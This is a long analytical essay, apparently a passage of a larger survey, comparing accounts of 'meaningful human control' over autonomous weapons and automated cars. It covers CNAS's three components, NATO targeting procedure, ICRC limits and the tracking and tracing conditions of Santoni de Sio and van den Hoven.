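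CNAS also described the components' purpose more modestly in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), delivered that April. It presented them as a finding about "meaningful human control in weapons today" that could help states see what might change, and expressly took no view on whether the concept was useful or necessary, or whether the CCW should adopt it. Just Security's *Defining "Meaningful Human Control" Over Autonomous Weapons*, a shorter version of the argument from the same project, calls the components "merely a starting point". In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, counts Horowitz and Scharre among the concept's critics, citing them as objecting to its continued use without consensus or a clear route to application.

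The April statement also calls the components "standards" that help to keep commanders legally and morally accountable. Using them as standards, rather than only as a description of existing practice, requires proof that the practice is acceptable. The cases show that ICRAC's conditions are not what people ordinarily mean by control over a weapon, but they do not show that ordinary control is good enough, least of all for the defensive systems, to which the evidence from Bode and Watts applies most directly.

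### Is lawfulness a usable threshold?

Crootof doubts that the three components would end the argument. States that now disagree about "meaningful" and "control" would disagree about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead. She still thinks this would be progress, since arguing over specific factors is more productive. She also sees some value in vagueness, because states often agree on a loose principle first and work out its content later, and a flexible term can adapt to weapons that do not yet exist.

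Horowitz and Scharre's wording is loose in ways that matter. In the second component they ask for enough information to "ensure" that the action is lawful, but elsewhere they ask for enough to "assess" whether it is. "Assess" fits their cases better, because hardly anyone could ensure lawfulness in the few seconds a fighter pilot has. The phrase "given what they know" could also seem to excuse a commander who knew very little and judged accordingly. Horowitz and Scharre's fuller explanation rules that out, because it requires enough information for an informed decision.

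The threshold does settle some cases. For the loitering munition sent to find an army lorry on a road outside a town, ICRAC's operator must be able to see an approaching bus and call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre would let the commander launch without either ability, provided the commander knew enough beforehand, including what the sensor might mistake for an army lorry, how long the weapon would search, and what traffic to expect on the road. If buses pass every twenty minutes and the weapon will circle for an hour, the commander can't judge the likely harm to passengers and should not launch it. If the army has closed the road, the commander probably can judge it. The commander must have the required knowledge at launch, which is harder the longer and wider the search.

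The standard is much less helpful when the commander has only partial information. Suppose a bus passes twice a day at irregular times, so the commander knows there is some risk but not how large it is. Horowitz and Scharre do not say how confident a person must be before attacking, or how hard that person must first try to find out more. They leave that to the law, and people who disagree about what the law demands of a commander will disagree about what information is sufficient.

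Tying the threshold to lawfulness also makes it hard to stay neutral between the two readings of the principle. If a person needs only the information that existing law calls for, the second component adds little to that law. This suits those who see control as a means of compliance, but not maximalists, who want control to matter even when an attack is lawful and would want the operator to know things that have no bearing on legality. Horowitz and Scharre maintain that information sufficient to judge lawfulness also secures moral responsibility. It does prevent a commander from pleading ignorance, but a decent commander would call off some lawful attacks and may need to know more to recognize them.

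### Does the crew of a defensive system choose its targets?

In Scharre's own terms, it does not. The crew has decided that the system may attack anything it recognises as an incoming threat while the automatic mode is on. This satisfies the first component only because Horowitz and Scharre ask for decisions about "the use of weapons", not about targets.

Although Scharre defines autonomous weapons by who selects the target, the three components do not require a person to select it, so an autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control. CNAS told the CCW that the components describe control over weapons "that are not autonomous". But Horowitz and Scharre partly derived the components from defensive systems that they classify as supervised autonomous weapons.

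If activating a defensive system counts as a sufficient decision, launching a Harpy to search for radars might too. Horowitz and Scharre could reply that a ship's defences protect one place against things flying towards it, under a crew that can switch them off, while a searching weapon covers more ground and may be impossible to recall. The summary of *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016) highlights the larger area, describing future weapons that would be free to select their own targets "over a wide area". The larger area is a good reason to treat the two differently, but the three components contain no limit on area, so a commander who wanted to launch a searching weapon would have to show only that they knew enough.

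The off switch gives the crew control only if they can tell in time that the machine is about to make a mistake. Bode and Watts doubt that they can, given the speed and complexity of these systems. They argue that an operator must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation sufficiently, be able to scrutinise the machine's choices without trusting it too much, and be able to abort. Apart from the ability to abort, these conditions are close to Horowitz and Scharre's. The two pairs disagree mostly about whether the crews of existing systems meet the conditions, and about when they have to. Bode and Watts treat the use of the weapon against a specific target as the decisive moment, while Horowitz and Scharre also count the earlier decisions to set the rules and turn the system on.

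### From control to judgment

A year after the paper, CNAS gave the CCW a slightly stricter version in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). CNAS said that people need sufficient time as well as sufficient information, and must be able to determine when a weapon is no longer appropriate and the engagements should stop. It also called for limiting a weapon's autonomy so that a failure could not become a catastrophe. It did not ask for "real-time supervision of weapons or perfect information", neither of which exists for a cruise missile. The limits on autonomy partly fill the gap left by the three components, although CNAS did not say where they should be set.

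Horowitz has since moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) explains that the US government has consistently opposed it because it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not have, let alone unguided ones. He would also drop talk of humans in, on or out of the loop because it falsely suggests that somebody is always watching. He prefers the Pentagon's requirement of appropriate human judgment, by which he means an informed human decision before the use of force.

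This version keeps the informed decision of 2015, and Roff had already argued in 2016 that the two terms mean essentially the same thing, but their emphasis differs. "Control" suggests something that might continue after launch, whereas in Horowitz's examples the human exercises judgment before it. In one example, a commander authorises force where the enemy has cut off communications, an operator launches a missile, and the missile finds its own target with a computer vision algorithm. Nobody can overrule it. Horowitz sees the same human judgment here as in the launch of today's radar-guided missiles, because an accountable person has authorised the force and the weapon. He extends this reasoning to a future autonomous aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would meet a much greater variety of situations and targets and would probably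 need far more human oversight. The "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier he finds it to imagine autonomous weapons working without a loss of accountability.

Horowitz was blunter about how little a person may know in a 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He describes a pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile in the belief that there is a legitimate target ahead. The missile later switches on its seeker and destroys the radar it detects, which might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. Horowitz calls this "the status quo". A pilot who had good grounds to expect a military radar away from civilians may have had sufficient information and been unlucky. But the long use of such missiles is no evidence that a pilot with no idea what was underneath the radar knew enough.

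In the same interview, he says the greater danger is with senior leaders, who may know little about AI and trust its recommendations too much, whereas operators have training and standard procedures. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes his warning earlier, in February of that year, of a widening gap between international talks that focus on the risks of military AI and armed forces that are rushing to adopt it.

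Scharre still uses the language of control and worries more about losing it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes automatic missile defence as a "very narrow domain" in which machines already control the fighting because people are too slow. He expects that domain to grow over several decades, until swarms of drones react to each other faster than anyone can follow. People might then set general guidance, like a coach on the sidelines, but could not intervene in time. He calls human control over warfare "absolutely essential", partly because nobody knows how to end a war fought at that speed. In August 2026 he discussed on CNN the dangers of handing targeting to machines, according to CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

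His example of what a person can add is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov had only minutes and was far from fully aware of what was happening. He later put the odds of a real attack at about even. But he knew that the satellite system was new and might not work, that an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly told his superiors that the warning was a malfunction.

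## The view that control lies in planning, limits and procedure

Some writers, several of them lawyers who study or advise armed forces, think that human control lies mainly in the work done before an attack. A pilot who fires at a radar may not know what is beneath it, but other people may have spent weeks finding out. On this view, people control a weapon by choosing its targets, deciding where and for how long it may operate, and following a procedure that checks those choices. If this is done well enough, they think, nobody has to watch the target at the moment of attack.

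### What people know at each step

NATO's procedure for planning attacks has six phases. *NATO's targeting process* (Roorda, 2015) describes what the law requires in each phase, and *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) adds what Ekelhof learned from more than fifty military practitioners. Before the procedure starts, the member states' representatives set political goals and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots.

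| Phase | What people do | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander turns political goals into military tasks | The aims and restrictions, but few individual targets |
| 2. Target development | Analysts and lawyers study, check and rank targets | What a target does and whether it is lawful, often before anyone has picked a weapon |
| 3. Weapon choice | Specialists match weapons to targets | The weapon's likely effects, including an estimate of harm to civilians |
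| 4. Authorisation | The commander approves the match and assigns it to a unit | The results of the earlier phases |
| 5. Execution | The unit plans in detail and attacks | Local conditions and timing, though the crew may not see the target |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts examine the results | Whether the weapon hit, and sometimes whom it harmed |

Target development can take months. To attack an oil refinery, for example, planners need someone who understands refineries, because a bomb in the wrong place could start a huge fire and ruin the plant for good. Other staff then check that the intelligence is correct and that the target still does what the analysts thought it did. They ask whether an attack would be lawful, what harm it might do to civilians, and what would happen if they left the target alone. Finally, a board that includes legal advisers presents the target to the commander, who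 approves it, rejects it or sends it back for more intelligence.

After all this, the crew may have little left to decide. On an ICRC blog, Ekelhof describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot has the compound's coordinates, a description of it and an estimate of the risk to civilians, but will probably never see it. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

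### Why Roorda and Ekelhof look beyond the operator

The F-16 pilot looks uncomfortably like the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof accepts that one could argue either way about whether the pilot makes an informed decision, but she suspects that this is the wrong question and would instead ask how the armed force as a whole keeps control over the decisions that matter. Campaigners want humans to keep selecting targets, and in this mission humans selected the target long before take-off. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* likewise complains that, after an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants, the public asks only about the operator and forgets the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

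Roorda argues that no rule of war requires an autonomous weapon itself to be able to tell soldiers from civilians. The law requires attacks to have lawful effects, and people can secure those effects by choosing where to use the weapon as well as by improving its sensors.

Ekelhof doubts that there is any one ultimate decision, whereas Roorda thinks one decision matters most, the one after which nobody can influence the violence that follows. For a sniper, it is the decision to pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, it comes at the last moment when they would still work. For a machine that hunts for tanks by itself, it is the decision to launch, even if the first shot is hours away.

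According to Roorda, the person who makes this decision must know at least:

- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon is likely to behave, and with what effects;
- how the situation might change before those effects occur;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the commander's orders require.

Anyone who cannot conclude from this that the attack will stay within the law should postpone or cancel it. Roorda asks for almost everything that decisional awareness includes, but accepts a forecast of the target area in place of a live view. He agrees with Horowitz and Scharre's three components, but points out that they apply to every weapon. He therefore thinks that meaningful human control adds nothing to the law and good procedure.

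### How limits make a forecast possible

Planners can make the forecast easier by restricting the weapon. Roorda suggests naming more specific targets, shrinking the area, shortening the time between decision and effect, and avoiding cluttered places. Soldiers can also cordon off an area or warn civilians to leave. Each measure leaves the decision-maker less to predict. Roorda notes that because a sophisticated weapon's behaviour is harder to understand, a commander may restrict it more tightly than a crude one.

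In 2021 the ICRC proposed turning such limits into law. Alongside its two bans, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, it recommended four kinds of restriction on all other autonomous weapons:

- They should attack only certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a school becomes a target only while fighters are using it, so its status can change after launch.
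- The duration, area and scale of use should be small enough for a person to judge a specific attack.
- The situations of use should be limited, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects.
- People should supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

In 2021 the ICRC gave the absence of civilians as an example of a limit, but it now states it as the limit itself (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC also insists on supervision, so it evidently does not think planning is enough.

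In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, offers a test for weighing such limits against each other. The first factor is time, measured from the moment people can no longer abort or divert the weapon to the last moment it could strike. The second is geography, meaning the size of the area and what is in it. The third is discernment, or how carefully the weapon distinguishes between things before it attacks. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors has to do very well on the rest.

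An antipersonnel mine can kill decades after soldiers lay it, and cannot tell a soldier from a child or an animal. Cook thinks it would fail the test of meaningful human control unless soldiers used it only where no civilians go and removed it in time. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, does much better because it chases a target someone has designated and is out of human control for only a few minutes, high in the air. A planned American vessel for hunting submarines, which could go 90 days without human contact, falls between the two. Cook would improve its score by making it check in regularly, patrol a smaller area or attack a narrower range of targets.

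Cook admits that his test leaves a large grey area for states to exploit, but replies that the rule of proportionality is just as vague. A bigger difficulty is that two of his factors, limits on time and area, help the commander foresee what will happen, whereas enough of the third, discernment, lets the machine make up for what the commander could not foresee. Cook's best case is a drone that identifies one particular target and checks that the expected harm to civilians is within a limit people have set. Asaro, who wants a human to judge near the time of each attack, would say that this leaves the machine to make a decision that only a human should make.

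### Roff and Moyes's three layers

Roff and Moyes also divide control into what people do before, during and after a conflict. Beforehand, designers should make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and armed forces should train people to use it. During the fighting, the commander needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the setting, and somebody must be able to act in time. Afterwards, people must answer for what they did. In a later piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff describes human control broadly as the structures that people create to manage war.

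But Roff and Moyes do not let the outer layers replace the middle one. Like Article 36, the group Moyes helps to run, they require a human judgment about each attack. They add that somebody must make this judgment at the tactical level, where the fighting takes place, so a general's orders for the campaign don't count. They fear that armed forces will stretch the word "attack". If a week's search across a province were one attack, one judgment at the start would satisfy the law, even though the commander would know almost nothing about what the weapon would hit.

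### Control that varies with the weapon

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini argue against applying one rule to every weapon. They criticise the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise enough control at the planning stage. They say this may work for targets that planners know about and can map, but it helps little with targets that turn up during a mission, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained after release.

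Amoroso and Tamburrini begin by identifying three functions for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Machines can make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In tests that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches. As an "accountability attractor", the person can bear criminal responsibility if the weapon does something unlawful. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

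Amoroso and Tamburrini then propose if-then rules for deciding how much control these functions require. Each rule matches what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works to one of Sharkey's five levels of control. For example, if a system only defends against incoming munitions and its surroundings are orderly enough, then a human may supervise it with a veto.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a human choose the target unless states agree on an exception. They see this default as their main difference from the ICRC, which would permit supervised weapons that attack objects as long as they stay within its limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the term "boxed autonomy" for a weapon that planners have confined but nobody supervises. They consider this confinement insufficient unless the limits on space and time are so tight that each targeting decision reliably traces back to a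 person.

### Ten minutes over the sea, twelve hours over a town

Suppose a loitering munition dives at any radar whose signal matches one on its list, and nobody can recall it after launch. A commander sends it over open sea for ten minutes to destroy an enemy warship. A patrol aircraft has just confirmed that no other vessel is within ten nautical miles of the search area. A merchant ship doing 20 knots covers a little over three nautical miles in ten minutes, so none can arrive before the search ends. The commander will not see the strike but can rule out nearly everything that would make it wrong, though the warship might still surrender in those ten minutes.

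Now the commander sends the same munition over a town for twelve hours to look for a mobile air-defence radar. At dawn the radar is in an empty goods yard. By noon the schools and the market are full, and the radar's crew may have parked it beside a hospital. The munition is as predictable as before, since it will dive at the radar in either place, but the commander can't predict who will be near the radar when it does.

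Roorda's decision-maker could launch over the sea but would have to narrow or cancel the mission over the town. On Cook's test, the town scores badly for time and geography, and the weapon's discernment can't make up for that because it recognises only radar signals, not bystanders. The ICRC's limits would exclude the flight over the town because civilians are there, and also the flight over the sea because nobody can intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini would insist that a person choose the target over the town. On the high seas, they might let a program select a crewed warship if a person then approved the attack, partly to check whether the crew had surrendered. Without a radio link, the commander would have to argue that limits of ten minutes and a small patch of sea were tight enough to count as a human decision.

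Planners could make the town more like the sea by closing the streets around the yard, flying a drone over it and then limiting the munition to ten minutes. But this works because somebody has just looked at the yard. The limits keep what that person saw true until the strike, so they prolong the person's awareness more than they replace it.

### When the scene changes

The F-16 case overstates how much control planning provides, because a compound does not move. When NATO forces find a mobile or unexpected target, they gather more data and seek approval before they attack it. A weapon that searches for a type of target skips this step. Planners have approved the category, but nobody has examined the particular radar or lorry that the weapon finds. The procedure that Roorda and Ekelhof describe therefore gives humans much more control over guided bombs than over searching weapons.

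The philosopher Susanne Burri holds that a conscientious commander can avoid unlawful harm by using an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise when an attack is permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must first be able to tell that the weapon can do this in a given place, and that this will remain true. They draw on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's condition that a commander controls an outcome only if the order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations. To claim such control, the commander must be confident that the battlefield matches the one in the plan. This confidence falls as more people and machines interact there, and a competent enemy will try to make sure the commander is wrong.

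Intelligence goes out of date even without enemy deception. In Ekelhof's example, insurgents use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later they have left and local people are moving back in. Planners keep updating their information until the attack, which again requires someone to watch the target. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control in use. That is too strong for an artillery shell, because the gunner cannot control it after firing and has to rely on foresight. The claim is much more convincing for a weapon that is still searching for targets hours after launch.

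### Who sees the whole attack?

Dividing control among several people also divides the knowledge among them. An analyst may approve a target without knowing which weapon will hit it, and a pilot may release the weapon without knowing much about the target. Each relies on the others, so an early error can carry through many later steps. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily details can lose sight of the objectives, until execution becomes "blind target servicing". Haste makes this more likely. She writes that NATO members learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s and in Libya in 2011 how easily they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks, after which they could only react to events.

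The commander who approves the target list probably sees the most information, but sees it before the attack. Roorda's answer is better than Ekelhof's because he requires one person to bring the information together at the point of no return. Roff and Moyes similarly suggest that the main accountability may belong to whoever most directly connects the parts of the system. That person does not need to have done the intelligence work or legal analysis, but must know what the others concluded, how old their information is and what would make it wrong, and must be free to refuse.

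This view assumes that people do the planning. Roorda wrote in 2015 that weapons are "never truly autonomous" because humans set the goals and choose the targets, and he dismissed a fully automated targeting process as very unrealistic. In 2018, Ekelhof described the Pentagon's Project Maven, which was meant to automate the analysis of drone video because people could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data. She warned that software that selects what analysts see, or labels someone a combatant, can influence the target list as much as a weapon does. A commander who signs such a list has followed the procedure, but may know little more about the people on it than the F-16 pilot knows about the compound.

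## The view that a system is controlled when it responds to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a commander can control a weapon without watching it strike. But they do not think following NATO's procedure is enough, because a commander can follow it without understanding the weapon. Their two conditions are that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and that its outcomes trace back to a person. Meeting these conditions requires someone to understand the system, but that person need not be the operator, and nobody has to watch the system act.

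### Guidance control

The account comes from the philosophy of free will. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described the kind of control that makes a person responsible for an ordinary act. They are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible even if everything they do has ordinary causes. This suited Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because if responsibility depended on a special human power to act free of causes, handing any decision to a machine might remove responsibility for it.

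Fischer and Ravizza call this kind of control guidance control, and it has two parts. First, the process that leads to the act, which they call the mechanism, must respond to reasons. This means that, in a broad enough range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know they should go out, but be too afraid to do so. They recognise the reason but cannot act on it, so they lack guidance control.

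Second, the mechanism must be the person's own. Someone who has been brainwashed may still respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that someone else put there. To own a mechanism, people must see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, and so remains responsible for the result.

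Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines and the people who work with them.

| For a person's act | For a system | What people must be aware of |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism responds to reasons | Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts | Nothing at the moment of action |
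| The mechanism is the person's own | Tracing: what the system does leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it | That person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible |

### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks their presence if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they weren't. A single correct report is weak evidence of tracking, since a system that never reports children is right whenever there are none.

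Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but it was sorting by the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system can do well in tests and still fail when the circumstances change.

The system must also respond to people's reasons. If a fact gives the commander reason to call off the attack, the attack should stop. This requires the system to detect the fact and act on the reason. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people working with swarms of robots, calls the first world-tracking and the second reason-tracking. A weapon fails at world-tracking if it cannot detect children it would otherwise spare, and at reason-tracking if it detects them and attacks anyway.

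Neither part requires anyone to be aware of anything when the system acts. The reasons may belong to designers or legislators instead of the operator. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out.

A system can meet this condition even when someone uses it to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They consider the weapon under control because it does what the commander wants, and the commander is clearly to blame.

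### Tracing

A driver too drunk to control a car is still responsible for crashing it, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers say the responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to everyone who designs, deploys or uses a machine. Airline pilots, for example, normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who failed to check the system beforehand may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. If the pilot did nothing wrong but an engineer neglected a duty, the responsibility may trace back to the engineer.

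The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and know that they will have to answer for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find Roorda too optimistic. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says that before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider whether it can obey the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take control of it. A procedure that requires commanders to consider all this cannot give them the ability to do so. Commanders also need enough training and experience to feel responsible for what the weapon does, since people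 who rely on computers may come to feel less responsible for the results.

It is less clear how much this person has to understand. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough, or whether the person needs an expert's knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski thinks the condition is intentionally vague so that designers can adapt it to different systems. Calvert and colleagues later devised a way of scoring the condition for automated driving.

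### A radar-seeking munition and a car

The loitering munition that dives at any radar on its list, and that nobody can recall, shows how the conditions apply to a weapon. Suppose a commander launches it over open sea just after a patrol aircraft has checked the area. The munition cannot recognise a merchant ship, but the system also includes the aircraft's crew and the commander. Had a merchant ship been nearby, the crew would have reported it and the commander would not have launched. The system therefore tracks this reason not to attack, even though nobody is watching when the munition strikes.

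A munition that operates over a town for twelve hours and recognises only radar signals does not respond to the commander's reasons. If the enemy parks the radar beside a hospital at noon, the commander has a strong reason to stop the attack, but nothing in the system responds to it. The commander could still meet the tracing condition by knowing that the munition recognises only radar signals and accepting responsibility for any deaths. If the commander was led to believe that it can recognise hospitals, the responsibility would have to trace back to someone else.

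The car in the fatal 2016 crash was a Tesla using Autopilot, a level 2 system. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who both worked on the Delft project, argue that it tracked some of the driver's reasons but not others. If he had braked, it would have slowed down. But he also wanted to reach his destination safely, and the car did not respond to that. It failed to detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its earlier warnings.

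It was also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. The driver may have overestimated both the car and his own ability to supervise it. The manufacturer may understand these limits better than any driver, but it can use its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the driver.

### From near reasons to distant ones

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the system's behavior. When a car turns right, the nearest reason is the driver's intention to steer right. More distant reasons are the driver's plan to get home, wish to go to bed early, and aim of doing well at work. Other people's reasons can be more distant still, such as the policies a government expresses in traffic law or the goals designers build into the car. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action, while distant ones are more general.

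The scale lets designers write rules for conflicts between reasons. Under one simple rule, the car responds to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate it with Lucy, who insists on driving herself home through fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck in her lane. It then steers around the wreck, because driving straight on would conflict with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and tries to drive past. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and instructs him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home.

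They do not insist on this rule, and say that another could give drivers more freedom. But they conclude that more automation can mean more human control, if it makes the car respond better to human reasons. John might disagree, because the legislators who created the duty to rescue control his car, and he has less control than he would have in an ordinary car.

### Four properties for designers

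Engineers cannot build directly from tracking and tracing, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties to design for. One of its examples is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself but requires the driver to supervise it constantly.

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the machine stays within it. Engineers already specify the conditions in which a car can operate. The moral domain adds the conditions in which it ought to, given reasons such as safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people.
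- The human and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. It is dangerous if the driver thinks that the car is in charge while its software treats the driver as in charge.
- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. The right to take over is of little use to a driver who gets an alert at the last second or has lost track of the road.
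- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision, including a designer, should be aware of that responsibility at the time. Afterwards, it should be easy to identify the decisions that led to an outcome.

A system that completely lacks one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough.

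The last two properties require some of the awareness that the original account did not. In 2018 it was enough for someone to be in a position to understand the system and their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their explicit links may require more. They do not require an aware driver in every car, but if the design relies on the driver to intervene, the driver must be able to do so. The car in their example does not monitor the driver's state, so it could easily fail this requirement.

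### When the driver, the maker and the pedestrian disagree

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system must respond to, because that depends on which norms and values it should follow. For example, a driver who is late may want to hurry past a pedestrian at the kerb who wants to cross, while the maker wants a smooth ride that will sell cars. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a car must obey all the traffic rules that society sets, and sometimes unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's own interpretation of them. This puts the law above the driver's hurry, but it protects the pedestrian only as far as lawmakers, designers or convention have taken pedestrians into account.

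The scale of reasons doesn't determine which reasons take priority. Someone still has to decide that, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes tracking as a basis for guidelines on everyday conflicts, such as those between pedestrian safety and traffic flow. *CARE-Drive* (2026) offers a way to test whether AI models that process images and text change their driving decisions systematically in response to explicit human reasons. Such a test could show that a model doesn't respond to pedestrians' reasons, but only if someone has first decided to include those reasons in the test.

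Even when people agree on whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour a single best action. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal. Similarly, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages may have several defensible responses, and no calculation would identify one as the best.

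Kozlovski argues that neither the moral design domain nor the scale of reasons allows for such cases, and that the scale would need a common unit that may not exist. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by distance and do not claim to measure their weight. But the ranking does not help when conflicting reasons are about equally distant, as when public policy favours both safe crossings and flowing traffic.

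Underdetermination also makes tracing harder. If software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, the doctor cannot justify the choice just by citing the first patient's age, because other factors may favour the second. The doctor would need to understand how the software traded off these factors.

### Which kind of reason?

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, typically a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. A driver makes the same kind of mistake by accelerating because the road looks clear when a child is about to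 run out.

Mecacci, Santoni de Sio and others had written mostly about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this focus does not fit guidance control. People with an irresistible addiction have motivating reasons for taking drugs, namely the desire for a high and the belief that the drugs will provide it. But they lack control because they cannot act on their good reasons to stop. If the Delft account rests on the same idea of control, the car must respond to the child, whatever the driver believes.

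Counting only normative reasons would change some of the account's verdicts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon in the deliberate unlawful attack meets the tracking condition because it follows the commander's own bad reasons. Under the narrower view, it would presumably fail. Kozlovski raises a different problem: a car that responds only to normative reasons might refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino. The refusal might be for the best, but it is hard to say that the passenger controls the car.

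Veluwenkamp also objects to using tracking to decide who is responsible. Some Delft researchers suggest that if a system responds to a person's reasons, that person is responsible for what it does. But in classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone, so tracking cannot single out the driver or the designer. Supporters of the account could reject such theories, or keep to motivating reasons and look for another foundation. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which makes the account depend even more on finding a person who understands the system.

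### Control with nobody watching

Asaro demands a human decision close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control events from a distance, through technology, as long as the right relation holds between their reasons and what happens. But they agree with Asaro and Noel Sharkey that the weapons of 2018 could not make the distinctions that the law requires. If such a weapon started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment, it would not be under meaningful human control. They leave open whether future weapons could be under such control in the right kinds of operation.

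This is a good answer to the claim that control always requires someone to be present, but it depends heavily on testing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". If the munition could be relied on to break off whenever the attack would be wrong, nobody would need to be watching when a civilian bus comes up behind an army lorry. But past success is weak evidence of such reliability, as the wolves and huskies example shows. Without better evidence, an alert operator may be the only part of the system that can respond to a reason nobody foresaw.

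Wood makes the opposite objection, that tracking is too strict a requirement, because people control many things that track no moral reasons. Wood imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. It lowers the temperature because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, although a visiting colleague could become ill in a cold room. Wood thinks the owner still has meaningful control of the thermostat but has failed to consider the colleague. Wood takes the same view of a weapon that planners have confined but nobody can recall.

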